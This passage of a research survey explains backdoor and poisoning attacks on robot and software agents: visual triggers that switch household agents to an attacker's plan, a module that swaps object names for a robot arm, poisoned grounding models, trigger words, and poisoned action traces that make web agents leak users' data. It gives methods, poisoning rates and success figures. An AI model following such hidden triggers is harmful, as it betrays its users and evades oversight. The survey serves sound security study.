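The switch comes at the trigger step, $\hat t$, when the object first becomes visible. If the knife first appears at step 5, the agent should pursue the user's task through step 4 and the attacker's from step 5 on. To build this switch into the training data, Zhan and colleagues let an ordinary vision-language model start on the user's task in a simulated home that contained a knife. As soon as the knife was visible, a script took over and carried out the attacker's plan. They kept only the part after the takeover, so each poisoned example pairs the user's instruction, and often a record of half-finished work on it, with an action that serves the attacker.

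The model receives only the current image, because vision-language models handle long series of images poorly. Once the trigger is out of sight, the record of past steps in its prompt can keep it on the new plan. In one of the two test environments, this record includes the agent's notes on what it saw and what it intended to do. If the agent writes that it will take the knife to the sofa, it can read that note at the next step. This is probably how the plan persists, although Zhan and colleagues did not test this by removing the record.

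Other backdoors lack this persistence. *When the World Lies* (2026) studies agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the result of each possible action. In one of its tests, the backdoored agent returned to its original goal as soon as the trigger disappeared, and completed the user's task every time. An attacker would have to keep that trigger in view to stay in control, whereas BEAT's trigger is meant to work after the agent sees it once.

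### Why an object is harder to learn than a word

In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models that plan for cars and home robots from written descriptions of the scene. Fixed trigger words, which always reach the model in the same form, worked nearly 100% of the time. When the trigger was a type of situation, such as a certain object standing by the road, the descriptions varied and success ranged from about 65% to 90%.

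Images vary much more than descriptions do. A knife seen from the side and the same knife seen from its tip share almost no pixels, and lighting and distance change the picture further. A backdoor that depends on one exact pattern can fail after a tiny change. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to respond to a three-by-three-pixel square in a fixed position. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut attack success from 100% to below 50%. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports that fixed-pattern triggers also worked much less well in front of a real camera as the angle and distance changed.

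A network can also respond to objects that only resemble the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), which tested wearable triggers such as bandanas, found that similar-looking items could activate the backdoor unless the attacker trained the model to ignore them. The attacker therefore has to make the network recognize the trigger across many different images without responding to objects that look much like it.

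BEAT's training data covers some of this variety. The project's web page, *Visual Backdoor Attacks on MLLM Embodied Decision Making via Contrastive Trigger Learning* (2025), shows four kinds of knife, two yellow vases and two blue ones. For training, Zhan and colleagues put the trigger in 16 places in one simulated environment and 33 in the other.

### Learning both plans, then learning when to switch

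Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The clean examples come from successful runs by several vision-language models in homes without the trigger. In the main tests on open models, poisoned examples made up 23% to 50% of the mixture, well above the 10% in GoBA.

After this stage, the model could carry out both plans but often chose the wrong one. In the worst case, the agent began reasoning towards the attacker's plan in 80% of runs that contained no trigger. The make-up of the data may explain this. Every poisoned example comes from a home with the trigger in it, and many come from partway through a task, so a network can partly predict the attacker's actions from the room or the history without finding the knife. Zhan and colleagues did not test which of these cues the model used.

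The second stage, contrastive trigger learning, removes those shortcuts with a form of preference training. For each poisoned run, Zhan and colleagues took the image from the trigger step. They then deleted the object from the simulated home and replayed the same earlier actions, which gave a matching image without the trigger. Call the two images $o_+$ and $o_-$. The instruction $\ell$ and the history $h$ are identical for both, and training teaches opposite preferences:

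$$\text{given } (\ell, h, o_-):\quad a_{\text{user}} \succ a_{\text{attacker}}$$
$$\text{given } (\ell, h, o_+):\quad a_{\text{attacker}} \succ a_{\text{user}}$$

The preferred action is to the left of the symbol $\succ$. The room and the history are the same in both cases, so a model that ignores the object will prefer the same action in both and get one wrong. The training also includes ordinary examples from the first stage so that the model keeps its general skill.

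Jiao and colleagues had used a looser version of this idea. They wrote descriptions of situations that nearly matched the trigger and paired them with normal decisions, which reduced false alarms. GoBA may have worked without a separate stage because its clean and poisoned recordings of each task already provided a contrast.

### How often the plan began and how often it finished

Zhan and colleagues tested BEAT in two simulated household benchmarks. In VAB-OmniGibson, the agent chooses from 20 fairly basic actions, such as turning left or grasping an object, and the attacker's plan is to move the knife to the sofa. In EB-ALFRED, the actions are broader, such as finding an object, and the attacker's plan is to pick up a vase and drop it on the floor. Each benchmark had 100 test scenarios with the trigger and 100 without, none of them used in training.

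An attack counted as successful only if the home ended up in the state the attacker wanted, so the attack success rate here is a target success rate. A separate measure, the F1 score, covers the start of the plan. It combines precision $P$, the share of switches that were correct, with recall $R$, the share of trigger steps at which the agent switched:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table compares plain fine-tuning on the poisoned mixture with the full two-stage method. Success rates are percentages, and "clean training" means fine-tuning without poison. OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o went through only the first stage.

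| Benchmark and model | User's task, clean training | User's task, plain → two-stage | Attacker's task, plain → two-stage | F1, plain → two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAB-OmniGibson, Qwen2-VL 7B | 17 | 10 → 18 | 47.6 → 77.9 | 0.713 → 0.923 |
| VAB-OmniGibson, InternVL3 8B | 19 | 11 → 23 | 46.5 → 74.1 | 0.562 → 0.951 |
| VAB-OmniGibson, GPT-4o | 27 | 23 (plain only) | 32.4 (plain only) | 0.517 (plain only) |
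| EB-ALFRED, Qwen2-VL 7B | 32 | 17 → 34 | 40.2 → 59.2 | 0.667 → 0.721 |
| EB-ALFRED, InternVL3 8B | 24 | 16 → 26 | 69.0 → 80.8 | 0.655 → 0.872 |
| EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o | 36 | 14 (plain only) | 55.8 (plain only) | 0.663 (plain only) |

The second stage raised attack success by 12 to 30 percentage points and brought false activations close to zero in every setting. It also restored clean success to about the level of a model trained without poison. Zhan and colleagues suggest it can even improve clean success, but the differences are only one to four runs in a hundred and could easily be due to chance.

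The two-stage models completed the user's task in at most 34% of runs and the attacker's in at least 59%. They get far more practice at the attacker's plan because it is always the same, while the user's tasks vary. Poor performance on ordinary tasks might not put users off, because the two open models completed only 0% to 1% of the tasks before fine-tuning, so the backdoored versions look like a large improvement.

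An attack success rate such as 77.9% can't come from exactly 100 runs, which suggests that the scoring left some out, perhaps those in which the agent never saw the trigger object. If so, the figures measure success only after the agent has seen the trigger, and an attacker who leaves a knife somewhere in a house would succeed somewhat less often.

The F1 scores can be used to estimate how many attacks began but did not finish. Since precision can't exceed 1, recall must be at least $F_1/(2-F_1)$. So on VAB-OmniGibson, at least 86% of trigger steps made the two-stage Qwen2-VL model switch plans, and at least 91% made the two-stage InternVL3 model switch. The agents finished the new plan in 78% and 74% of runs, respectively, so they began it and failed in a fair number of runs. In their error analysis, Zhan and colleagues also found that after switching, these agents sometimes faced the wrong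 way, failed to grasp the knife or could not recover from a failed movement.

On EB-ALFRED, the same calculation gives minimums of 56% and 77%, while 59% and 81% of attacks finished. Most of the attacks that failed there never began. The vase was sometimes small or partly hidden, and an agent already carrying something had to put that down before picking up the vase. The knife was easier to notice because VAB-OmniGibson draws a numbered box around each relevant object in the image, including the trigger. EB-ALFRED had no such boxes in these tests, so it is the better guide to what an agent could recognise unaided, although no test used a real robot.

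Zhan and colleagues also tested knives in places where they never appeared in the training data, including bathrooms, gardens, garages and supermarkets. The backdoor activated in 92.3% of 27 tasks, which means it failed in about two. This figure measures only whether the agent started the plan, and they don't report how often the knife reached a sofa. They describe attack success in familiar settings as near-perfect, but that description fits the activation scores better than the completion rates, which were 74% to 78%.

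### An attacker who trains the whole model

BEAT assumes that the attacker fine-tunes the model and then publishes it as an ordinary improved version, for instance on a model-sharing site. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) separates attacks that manipulate the training procedure from those that insert poisoned samples into the data. BEAT does both, so its best results do not show what someone could achieve just by contributing poisoned recordings to a dataset that others train on.

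The results for plain fine-tuning are closer to that case and much less favourable to an attacker. Clean success fell in all six comparisons, by more than half for GPT-4o on EB-ALFRED, and the false activations would be easy to notice. Poison also made up a very large share of these models' training data. When Zhan and colleagues reduced that share to about 9% for Qwen2-VL on VAB-OmniGibson, adding the second stage multiplied attack success by more than five, so plain fine-tuning alone must have succeeded less than 20% of the time. A contributor might try to supply the contrasting pairs as well, but the developer would have to use them for preference training, and Zhan and colleagues did not test this.

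GPT-4o was harder to backdoor, even for an attacker who could choose all the fine-tuning data. Zhan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the attack initially failed every time, even with as many poisoned examples as clean ones. They attribute this to the model's safety training. Further training that concentrated on the moment when the agent switches plans produced the figures in the table. They could not add the second stage because the service did not offer preference training with images. Because OpenAI keeps the weights, an attacker also can't post a fine-tuned GPT-4o for download and would have to offer access to a finished agent instead.

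Once someone downloads the model, its publisher no longer controls it, and users often write their own system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each task. With a reworded prompt, Qwen2-VL switched plans as reliably as before on VAB-OmniGibson, but the share of attacks it completed fell from 77.9% to 65.9%. Adding an instruction to avoid harmful actions had almost the same effect, lowering the share to 64.7%. The safety instruction may therefore have reduced completed attacks only because it changed a familiar prompt.

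Further training is a bigger obstacle to the attack. A small amount of fine-tuning on clean examples reduced BEAT's attack success to 0%. Further training had a smaller effect on the navigation agents in He et al., where reinforcement learning that rewarded only good navigation cut the backdoor's success from 100% to 73%. BEAT is therefore mainly a threat to people who use a downloaded agent without training it further. Zhan et al. argue that many users will do this because fine-tuning a vision-language model takes more computing power than they have.

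## Changing how a robot reads the words of an instruction

Many robots divide the work between several models. A language model breaks the user's instruction into steps, a vision-language model finds the objects named in those steps and returns their positions, and control code moves the arm there. The language model passes the object names to the vision-language model as text. An attacker who can change that text can send the arm to the wrong object even when every other part works correctly. In *Robot Collapse*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) built such an attack, called TrojanRobot, and tested it on a physical arm.

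### One instruction, two lists of objects

One test instruction is to move a knife to a bin. In the clean system, the language model plans to grasp the first object, carry it to the second and let go. It passes two names, "knife" and "bin", to the vision-language model, which finds both objects in the camera image. The arm then drops the knife in the bin.

TrojanRobot adds a module between the two models. The module receives the camera image and the list of names. It returns the list unchanged unless the attacker's trigger object (a yellow CD, for instance) is in view. When the trigger is in view, the module returns a different list, and a language model writes the new names into the request. The vision-language model then correctly finds whatever the altered request names. The plan has the same steps (grasp, carry and let go) but now serves a different goal.

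Wang and colleagues tested three ways of changing the list. The permutation attack moves the last name to the front:

$$[O_1, O_2, \dots, O_k] \;\rightarrow\; [O_k, O_1, \dots, O_{k-1}]$$

With two objects this is a swap, so the arm tries to pick up the bin and put it on the knife. The stagnation attack replaces every object name with the first one, so the arm tries to move the knife to where it already is. The intentional attack replaces the last object name with one the attacker chooses. In the paper's example, a knife that the user wanted next to some fruit goes to a person instead.

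Stagnation is task disruption, and the intentional attack is goal replacement, though the attacker chooses only part of the new goal. Permutation is harder to classify because it gives the arm a definite new task, but that task depends on what the user said and may be impossible.

Only the "vanilla" version of TrojanRobot involves training on poisoned data. For it, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned moondream2, a small open vision-language model, on 270 phone photographs paired with lists of objects. Half of the photographs contained the trigger, and those were paired with the permuted list. The three "prime" versions, one for each attack, use GPT-4o with a written prompt that describes the trigger object and the change to make. They involve no training, so the attack isn't in any model's weights. By the definition used here, a prime version isn't a backdoor in a model, although the whole robot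 behaves as if it had one.

Neither kind changes the robot's own models or their training data. The attacker has to get the extra module into the system, which Wang and colleagues think could happen when a company pays an outside supplier to connect the parts. A supplier with that much access could also swap the names with a few lines of ordinary code, so the model is useful mainly for recognising the trigger in a camera image. TrojanRobot is therefore better evidence of the danger of an untrustworthy supplier than of a poisoned dataset.

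### Eighteen instructions on a UR3e arm

The main physical tests used a UR3e arm and 18 everyday instructions, repeated three times. Wang and colleagues tried four vision-language models to find the objects: OWLv2, MiniGPT-v2 and two releases of Qwen-VL-Max. An attack counted as successful if the arm carried out the altered action. The table gives the average success rate in per cent.

| Model that finds the objects | User's task, no attack | Vanilla (permutation) | Prime, permutation | Prime, stagnation | Prime, intentional |
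|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 35 | 15 | 17 | 33 | 19 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 31 | 9 | 24 | 43 | 0 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 89 | 19 | 50 | 72 | 83 |
| Qwen-VL-Max, later release | 80 | 24 | 48 | 74 | 76 |
| Average | 59 | 17 | 35 | 56 | 44 |

The attack needs a capable robot. With OWLv2 or MiniGPT-v2, the arm completed only about a third of the user's tasks even without an attack, and a model that can't find the user's bin often can't find the attacker's object either. This may explain the attack's zero success rate with MiniGPT-v2. With Qwen-VL-Max, the intentional attack succeeded almost as often as ordinary tasks did.

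Four of the 18 instructions, such as turning off a light, name only one object. Reordering or repeating a list of one item changes nothing, so permutation and stagnation could succeed on at most 14 of the 18 instructions, or 78%. The stagnation attack came close to that limit with both releases of Qwen-VL-Max. When Wang and colleagues tested the GPT-4o module alone on images from the arm's camera, it returned the intended list in 77.8% of triggered cases for both attacks, which matches the limit. The permutation attack therefore lost most of its remaining successes after this step, as would be expected if the new task was to lift a bin or an umbrella stand.

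The permutation prompt also reduced the robot's success on untriggered tasks from 59% to 50%. Its trigger was a blue block, and GPT-4o sometimes mistook a blue bin or a blue umbrella for it. The other two prompts caused no such loss.

The vanilla version succeeded in only 17% of runs on the UR3e, far below the rate in the team's first report. In *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) had used a smaller arm and run four instructions five times each, and the attack succeeded in 15 of the 20 runs (75%). Tests of the fine-tuned module suggest that it responded less reliably in unfamiliar conditions. It gave the attacker's answer for 38% of new phone photographs containing the trigger and 32% of pictures from the UR3e's camera, but never when the camera viewed the scene from a steep angle, above 60 degrees. Unfamiliar instructions reduced its success more than unfamiliar images did. The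 module had learned its response from a few hundred photographs, whereas GPT-4o could already recognise the trigger object and follow the prompt for any list.

In four simulated robot systems, the prime attacks averaged between 86% and 90%, about twice their average on the real arm.

### Poisoning the model that finds things

An attacker could also leave the names unchanged and corrupt the model that locates what they refer to, making the grounding wrong even though the request is right. The clearest experiments are on programs that operate a computer using images of its screen. These programs also divide the work between models. One selects an action, such as clicking the search button, and another converts "search button" into a position on the screen.

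*VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) poisoned the training data of the second model. Each clean example pairs a screenshot and a description of an item with the item's position. The poisoned examples add a small patch of visual noise to the screenshot and give the patch's position instead. The model learns to ignore the description when the patch is present, much as GoBA's planted object overrode the instruction.

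When a tenth of the training data was poisoned, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL pointed to the patch in 94.8% of triggered tests. Its accuracy on clean screens was 78.7%, compared with 79.0% for an unpoisoned model. Ye and colleagues then confined the poisoned training to one part of the network at a time. The model pointed to the patch in 95.9% of triggered tests when they trained only the part that processes images, and in 88.4% when they trained only the language part. In a smaller version of the model, the rates were 93.8% and 77.2%. The backdoor can therefore be almost entirely in the part that processes images, with no change to how the model processes the words.

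In these tests, an attack succeeds if the agent chooses one wrong position to click. The effect of that click depends on what the attacker has put there, such as an advertisement with the patch inside its picture. The patch also has to be on the item the attacker wants the agent to click.

*IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker pick a different target for every picture. The researchers trained a second network to turn a description of any object into a faint pattern across the whole image, and trained the vision-language model to find the object that the pattern encodes. This task is harder to learn, and the attack works less often. At a 5% poisoning rate, the most vulnerable of three models, InternVL-2.5, marked the attacker's object in 66.9% of triggered tests on one set of everyday photographs and 32.3% on web pages. On photographs, the model's box had to overlap the box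 around the attacker's object by more than half to count as a success. The model's clean accuracy on the photographs fell by less than one point. Similar patterns succeeded only about 4% of the time on a model without the backdoor, so most of the effect came from the altered weights.

Neither team tested a robot arm. If a robot used a corrupted model of this kind to find objects, the request and the language model's plan would both still contain the word "bin", but the corrupted model would give the robot the position of a different object.

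### A trigger word that freezes the arm

An attacker can train a vision-language-action model to react to a word added to the instruction, even though the model is a single network with no list of names to alter. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (July 2026) tested how few examples this takes. They used SmolVLA, a small robot model meant for affordable hardware, and a low-cost SO-101 arm that had to put a Lego brick on a black square.

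They recorded 400 demonstrations and used 320 for training. They added zero, one or three poisoned episodes to the training set, for poisoning rates of 0%, 0.3% and 0.9%. Each poisoned episode paired an instruction beginning with the trigger word with a single unchanging arm position, whatever the task. They tested each model on three wordings of the task, each without the trigger word and with it at the front, in the middle and at the end. They ran each of these 12 instructions ten times, for 120 runs per model.

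| Poisoned episodes | Task completed, no trigger word | Task completed, trigger word present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

The unpoisoned model (top row) also did worse when the word was present, presumably because it had never seen an instruction like that. The effect of one poisoned episode is therefore the fall from 27.8% to 6.7% (from 25 successes to six in 90 runs), not the whole fall from 50%.

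A second measurement shows that the two poisoned models failed in different ways. Bühler and Schutera compared each model's predicted movements with those in the 80 held-out demonstrations. They scored the match on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the closest in the experiment and 0 the most distant. Without the trigger word, all three models scored about 0.94. With it, the model trained on one poisoned episode still scored 0.94. Its arm moved towards the brick much as usual, but too imprecisely to finish the task, so the model had not really learned the attacker's behaviour. The model trained on three poisoned episodes scored 0.17 and moved to the fixed position. Its score was lowest, at 0.05, when the trigger word was at the front of the instruction, as in training, and rose to 0.27 when the word was at the end. The backdoor worked in all three places in the instruction, but its effect was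 weaker further from the trained place.

This is task disruption, because the attacker chooses the position in which the arm stops, but that position achieves nothing. Bühler and Schutera leave substituting another task to future work. The limit comes from their choice of target, since BackdoorVLA's phrase could make a robot carry out an entirely different task.

Bühler and Schutera are more concerned about where the training data comes from. People who build robots with LeRobot, the open-source platform used in the experiment, share recordings from homes and laboratories, and some contributors may be dishonest. LeRobot's community collection held 481 datasets and about 22,900 episodes. At the same 1% rate, an attacker would have to contribute about 230 episodes, but wouldn't need a robot to make them because they can be assembled from existing frames. The researchers don't know whether the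 attack would work at that scale, or whether far fewer episodes would be enough. In either case, they argue that developers should treat the origin of robot data as a major security question.

### When the word does nothing

Bühler and Schutera trained only one model at each poisoning rate, so their result could depend on luck in training. *DropVLA* suggests that a small number of poisoned recordings may implant a trigger word in one training run and fail in another. Xu and colleagues ran the training for their gripper-opening attack three times in each setting. With a word as the only trigger and 5% of the recordings poisoned, the attack worked every time. Its success rate averaged 66.7% at 1.25% poisoning and 31.2% at 0.31%, with standard deviations above 50 points. With only three runs, these figures almost certainly mean that two of the three models at 1.25% learned the word almost perfectly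 and one hardly at all, while at 0.31% only one learned it.

The standard form of the attack combines a word in the instruction with a red mark in the camera image. Xu and colleagues trained a model with both triggers and then removed them one at a time. The gripper opened in 100% of runs with only the mark and in 1% of runs with only the word. The model had learned to respond to the mark but not the word, although its poisoned training data contained both.

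The mark also carried over to new tasks much better than the word did. Xu and colleagues trained on LIBERO's Spatial suite and tested on the Goal suite, which has different instructions. The mark worked in 96.3% of usable runs and the word in 0.7%, or one run in 138. But the mark's success depended on its position in the image. Moving it from the corner to the centre cut success from 99.5% to 0.5% for the model trained on the mark alone. This probably contributed to the attack's low success on a real arm, where the trigger was a blue cube whose position in the image changed as the camera moved.

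*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why words make weak triggers for brief movements. A word stays in the instruction for the whole recording, but the attacker changes only a few of the actions. In one example, the attacker replaces 23 actions in a long recording, so in nearly every frame the network can predict the right action without using the phrase. Xu and colleagues' mark predicts the change much better because it appears when the gripper should open. *FlowHijack* (2026) reports a more general obstacle. Text triggers were less practical in its preliminary tests because robot models rely mostly on vision.

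Training can, however, make a network's actions depend on the words. Liu and colleagues pair each altered recording with its clean original and train on the difference between the two, which gives the few changed actions more weight. An ordinary-sounding phrase then makes the robot fail in a way that the attacker chose and that looks like an everyday mistake, such as closing its gripper too early or releasing an object a set distance from its destination.

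Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, get a similar effect by using contrasting cases. Their trigger combines a starting position of the arm with a word in the instruction. A second word makes the model behave normally when the arm is in the same position. As with BEAT's paired images, only one thing differs between the two cases, so the network has to attend to the word. On two SmolVLA tasks, the versions with this switch produced the attacker's action in 63% to 71% of tests with the first word and in none with the second. However, these results came from poisoning 20% of the demonstrations. The tests also scored predictions on recorded frames, so the figures don't measure how often a moving robot would fail.

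### What each attack alters

These attacks intervene at different points between the instruction and the movement, so they leave different evidence. TrojanRobot changes the object names after the planner has read the instruction correctly. If the robot logs the text passing between its models, an investigator could find the swap by comparing the name the planner wrote, such as "bin", with the name the vision-language model received. When the vision-language model itself is corrupted, those names match, so the investigator would have to check the position it returned against the image, perhaps with a second model.

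SmolVLA's trigger word changes the network's response to the whole instruction, and DropVLA changes a single movement while the robot otherwise does the right task with the right object. Neither attack leaves a list of names to compare, so an investigator would have to examine the network's internal activity, as in the destination-word study. That is much more work than reading a log.

The attacks also differ in how suspicious the robot's behaviour looks. An arm that stops in the same odd position whenever a certain word appears is easy to notice, while a dropped cup could be an ordinary slip. Under TrojanRobot's intentional attack, the arm picks up the object the user named and carries it smoothly to the wrong place, so a person watching would have to remember the instruction to notice the error.

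## Poisoned action records for web and tool-using agents

A software agent can serve an attacker and still finish the user's job, for example by sending a customer's details to the attacker between two steps. A robot arm has less freedom because it can't reach for the attacker's object and the user's at the same time. Developers train software agents on traces that can run to dozens of steps, and an attacker may need to alter only one step.

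### The first experiments

In 2024 Yang and colleagues classified backdoors in software agents by what the trigger changes and where it appears. Some backdoors change the agent's final result, and their trigger can be in the user's request or in something the agent reads while working, such as a list of search results. Others change only the intermediate steps and leave the result correct, as when an agent always picks the attacker's translation tool. The *BackdoorAgent* framework (2026) sorts attacks by the part of the agent they enter (planning, memory or tool use) and tracks how the corruption spreads when later steps reuse earlier output.

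Yang and colleagues tested both trigger positions on an agent that buys goods in a simulated online shop. The agent was built on the language model Llama 2. In one version, the trigger was a request for a certain kind of shoe, and the backdoored agent then searched only among one brand's products. In the other, the agent searched normally but bought that brand whenever it appeared in the results. Fifty poisoned traces, or 2.6% of the training data, made the first backdoor work in every test and the second in 78% of tests. With five poisoned traces, the rates were 37% and 17%. For comparison, agents without a backdoor bought the brand in 7% to 9% of tests of the second version.

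These backdoors fall between goal replacement and an added action. The user asks for shoes and gets shoes, but they suit the request less well. With 50 poisoned traces, the agents completed at least as many purchases as agents trained on 50 harmless extra traces. The score for how well the purchase matched the request fell from about 62 to 48 in the first version and from 55 to 40 in the second. Ordinary shoppers would trigger such a backdoor just by asking for shoes, and would have little reason to suspect anything.

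The original dataset contained translations done with three tools, and Yang and colleagues created the translation backdoor by raising the share that used the attacker's tool. As that share rose, the agent chose the tool more often and still completed about as many tasks. Every trace in such a dataset is genuine, so a reviewer who read the traces one at a time would find nothing wrong.

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) backdoored agents for three jobs: running a computer by typed commands, browsing the web and shopping. In their active attack, the attacker types the trigger into the agent's instructions, which requires access to the running agent. In their passive attack, the attacker leaves the trigger where the agent will find it, such as on a web page. When triggered, the shopping agent bought a planted product regardless of the request, an example of goal replacement. The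 computer-running agent downloaded malicious software and then returned to the user's question, an example of an added action.

Across three models and two fine-tuning methods, the agents took the attacker's action in 85% to 100% of triggered tests and never without the trigger. However, Wang and colleagues had poisoned half of the training data. When they cut the poisoned share to a fifth, the attack's success rate on the task of operating a computer fell from 85% to 35% with one fine-tuning method and stayed at 100% with the other. The amount of poison an attacker needs therefore depends partly on how the developer trains the model, which an attacker who only supplies data can't control.

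### From a web page to a trained agent

The most detailed study of poisoned traces is *Malice in Agentland*, which Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, released in October 2025 and later revised. One of their attackers supplies poisoned traces to a developer, and another tampers with the websites or tools where the developer collects traces. (They also studied backdoored base models.)

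An attacker who supplies the traces has to change only one step. Write a trace as a series of observations and actions:

$$(o_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ (o^\dagger,a^\dagger),\ \dots,\ (o_T,a_T)$$

The observation $o^\dagger$ looks ordinary but contains the trigger, and $a^\dagger$ is the attacker's action. The other steps are clean.

Boisvert and colleagues tried this on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves the simulated customers of an online shop, using tools to look up and change their orders. In the poisoned traces, the agent looks up a customer's record, which contains the trigger, and sends the customer's details to an outside server. It then completes the request as usual. In WebArena, an agent carries out tasks on realistic websites, reading each page as text. The trigger there can be text that is invisible to a person viewing the page, and the attacker wants the agent to send the user's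 goal to an outside server.

The other attacker gets the same kind of step into the dataset by misleading the teacher agent. In the WebArena test, the teacher was a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters that explored websites on its own. Suppose it opens a page on which the attacker has hidden an instruction to AI agents. Its observation is now

$$o^\dagger = (o, j),$$

where $o$ is the page's normal content and $j$ is the injected instruction. If the teacher obeys, it takes the attacker's action $a^\dagger$ and goes on exploring.

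Because the teacher had no set task, a second model then reads a summary of the recorded steps and writes a goal that would explain them. A third model rates how well the steps fit that goal, and the developer keeps only the recordings with high ratings. A recording with one odd action among many sensible ones can still get a high rating, and 1,242 poisoned samples got through.

The developer now fine-tunes a smaller student model on the recordings. The dataset doesn't mark $a^\dagger$ as a mistake, so supervised fine-tuning makes the student more likely to take that action whenever it observes $o^\dagger$, just as it does for the teacher's good decisions. Later, when the student is working for a real user and opens a page with the same hidden text, it sends the user's goal to the attacker's server and can then go back to the task.

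If the teacher ignored the injected instruction, its recording would pair the hidden text with a normal action, which would train the student to ignore the text too. This route therefore works only if the teacher is easy to mislead when the developer makes the recordings.

In the τ-Bench version, the attacker controlled one of the agent's tools and put the injected instruction in that tool's output. Poisoned traces made up 5% of the training data, compared with 2.3% in WebArena. The τ-Bench student leaked data in every triggered test, and the WebArena student did so in 92% of its tests. Training also raised task success from 23% to 44% on τ-Bench, where a model trained on clean traces reached 42%, and from under 1% to 16% on WebArena. A developer who looked only at task success would conclude that the training had gone well.

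A teacher model can also have its own backdoor. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) studies training in which the teacher supervises the student online instead of supplying finished recordings. A student can inherit the teacher's hidden response to a trigger even if the attacker doesn't control the student's training settings or directly give it malicious examples.

### How many samples it takes

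For the direct route on τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues started with about 4,000 clean traces from 500 training tasks and tested the trained agents on 115 other tasks, three times each. For WebArena, they used a public dataset of about 45,000 steps and 165 test tasks, each run twice. The student models were Qwen 2.5 models for τ-Bench, and a Qwen 2.5 model and Llama 3.1 8B for WebArena. Attack success is the share of triggered tasks in which the agent takes the attacker's action at least once.

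| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Poisoning rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | smallest number with any effect |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

A τ-Bench sample is a whole conversation, while a WebArena sample is one page and the action that follows it. An attacker on WebArena therefore needs more samples but may have less to write.

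On τ-Bench, the backdoor almost never worked with 80 samples but almost always worked with 100. The conflict between clean and poisoned examples seen in robot models may be the reason, although Boisvert and colleagues did not measure it. The threshold could also vary between training runs, as it seemed to with DropVLA's trigger word. According to the abstract of the paper's first version, poisoning 2% of traces gave over 80% success, which fits the WebArena results but not the 1.0% on τ-Bench.

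With 5% of the data poisoned on τ-Bench, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. With 25% poisoned, it succeeded 99.7% of the time on the smallest model too. That model's lower rate at 5% probably means that it learns rare patterns more slowly.

Model size mattered even more when the agents changed jobs. Boisvert and colleagues tested agents trained on the shop, with the trigger, on customer service for an airline. At a 5% poisoning rate, the seven-billion-parameter model still leaked data in 82% of tests, but the three-billion-parameter model in only 1%. With half of the training data poisoned, the smaller model leaked data in every shop test and 55% of airline tests. A developer who adapts a poisoned agent to a related job can't assume the backdoor will stop working, at least in models with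 seven billion parameters.

In WebArena, the wording of the trigger had a large effect on attack success. At a 5% poisoning rate, a passage of normal prose worked in 98.2% of tests, while a string of random-looking codes of about the same length worked in 8.4%. Raising the rate to 25% brought the random string up to 59.0%, but the agent's task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. Boisvert and colleagues think that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of ordinary language. This favours the attacker, because reviewers are also less likely to notice a trigger that reads like normal text. Making the normal passage five times longer lowered attack success to 90.9%.

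Boisvert and colleagues say the poisoned agents consistently match clean ones in task success, which slightly overstates the results. On τ-Bench, the seven-billion-parameter model completed 41.7% of tasks after clean training and between 35.4% and 39.1% after direct poisoning at different rates. These differences could be due to chance, though the poisoned model scored lower at all three rates. They would matter only to a developer who had a clean version of the same model to compare with. The obvious comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, which completed 22.6% of tasks.

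### Telling the backdoor from prompt injection

The misled-teacher tests have a complication. When Boisvert and colleagues tested the student, they used the same injected instruction that had misled the teacher. An agent with no backdoor might obey that instruction too, since it openly tells agents what to do. So they also tried the text on the student model before fine-tuning:

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the teacher's traces |
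|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena | 41% | 92% |

Training therefore accounted for most of the effect on τ-Bench and a little over half of the effect on WebArena. A student trained on clean traces would have been a better baseline, because any fine-tuning makes an agent better at carrying out actions, including the one requested in the injected text. The untrained WebArena model completed fewer than 1% of its normal tasks, so it may sometimes have failed to leak data because it couldn't carry out the necessary actions.

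The student learns to obey one particular injection, which is a weaker backdoor than one with a meaningless trigger because the attacker has to show the student the full instruction again, where a person or a filter might notice it. The first version of the paper describes a more dangerous form, in which the attacker's page contains both an instruction to mislead the teacher and a separate, harmless-looking trigger. If the student learned to respond to the trigger alone, the attacker could later leave out the instruction. The tests with the full instruction don't show whether this would work. The direct route produces agents that respond to harmless-looking text, because the attacker writes the bad action into the trace and doesn't have to persuade a teacher to take it.

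### Leaking data and leaving the site

In all of these tests, the triggered agent leaks data and can still do its job. Boisvert and colleagues also trained a web agent to go to a website of the attacker's choosing when it met the trigger, which conflicts with its job. The table compares this attack with the data leak on WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned in each case. The two leaking agents had triggers of different lengths.

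| Attacker's action | Attack success | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Leak the user's goal, shorter trigger | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Leak the user's goal, longer trigger | 90.9% | 16.0% |
| Go to the attacker's website | 69% | 5% |

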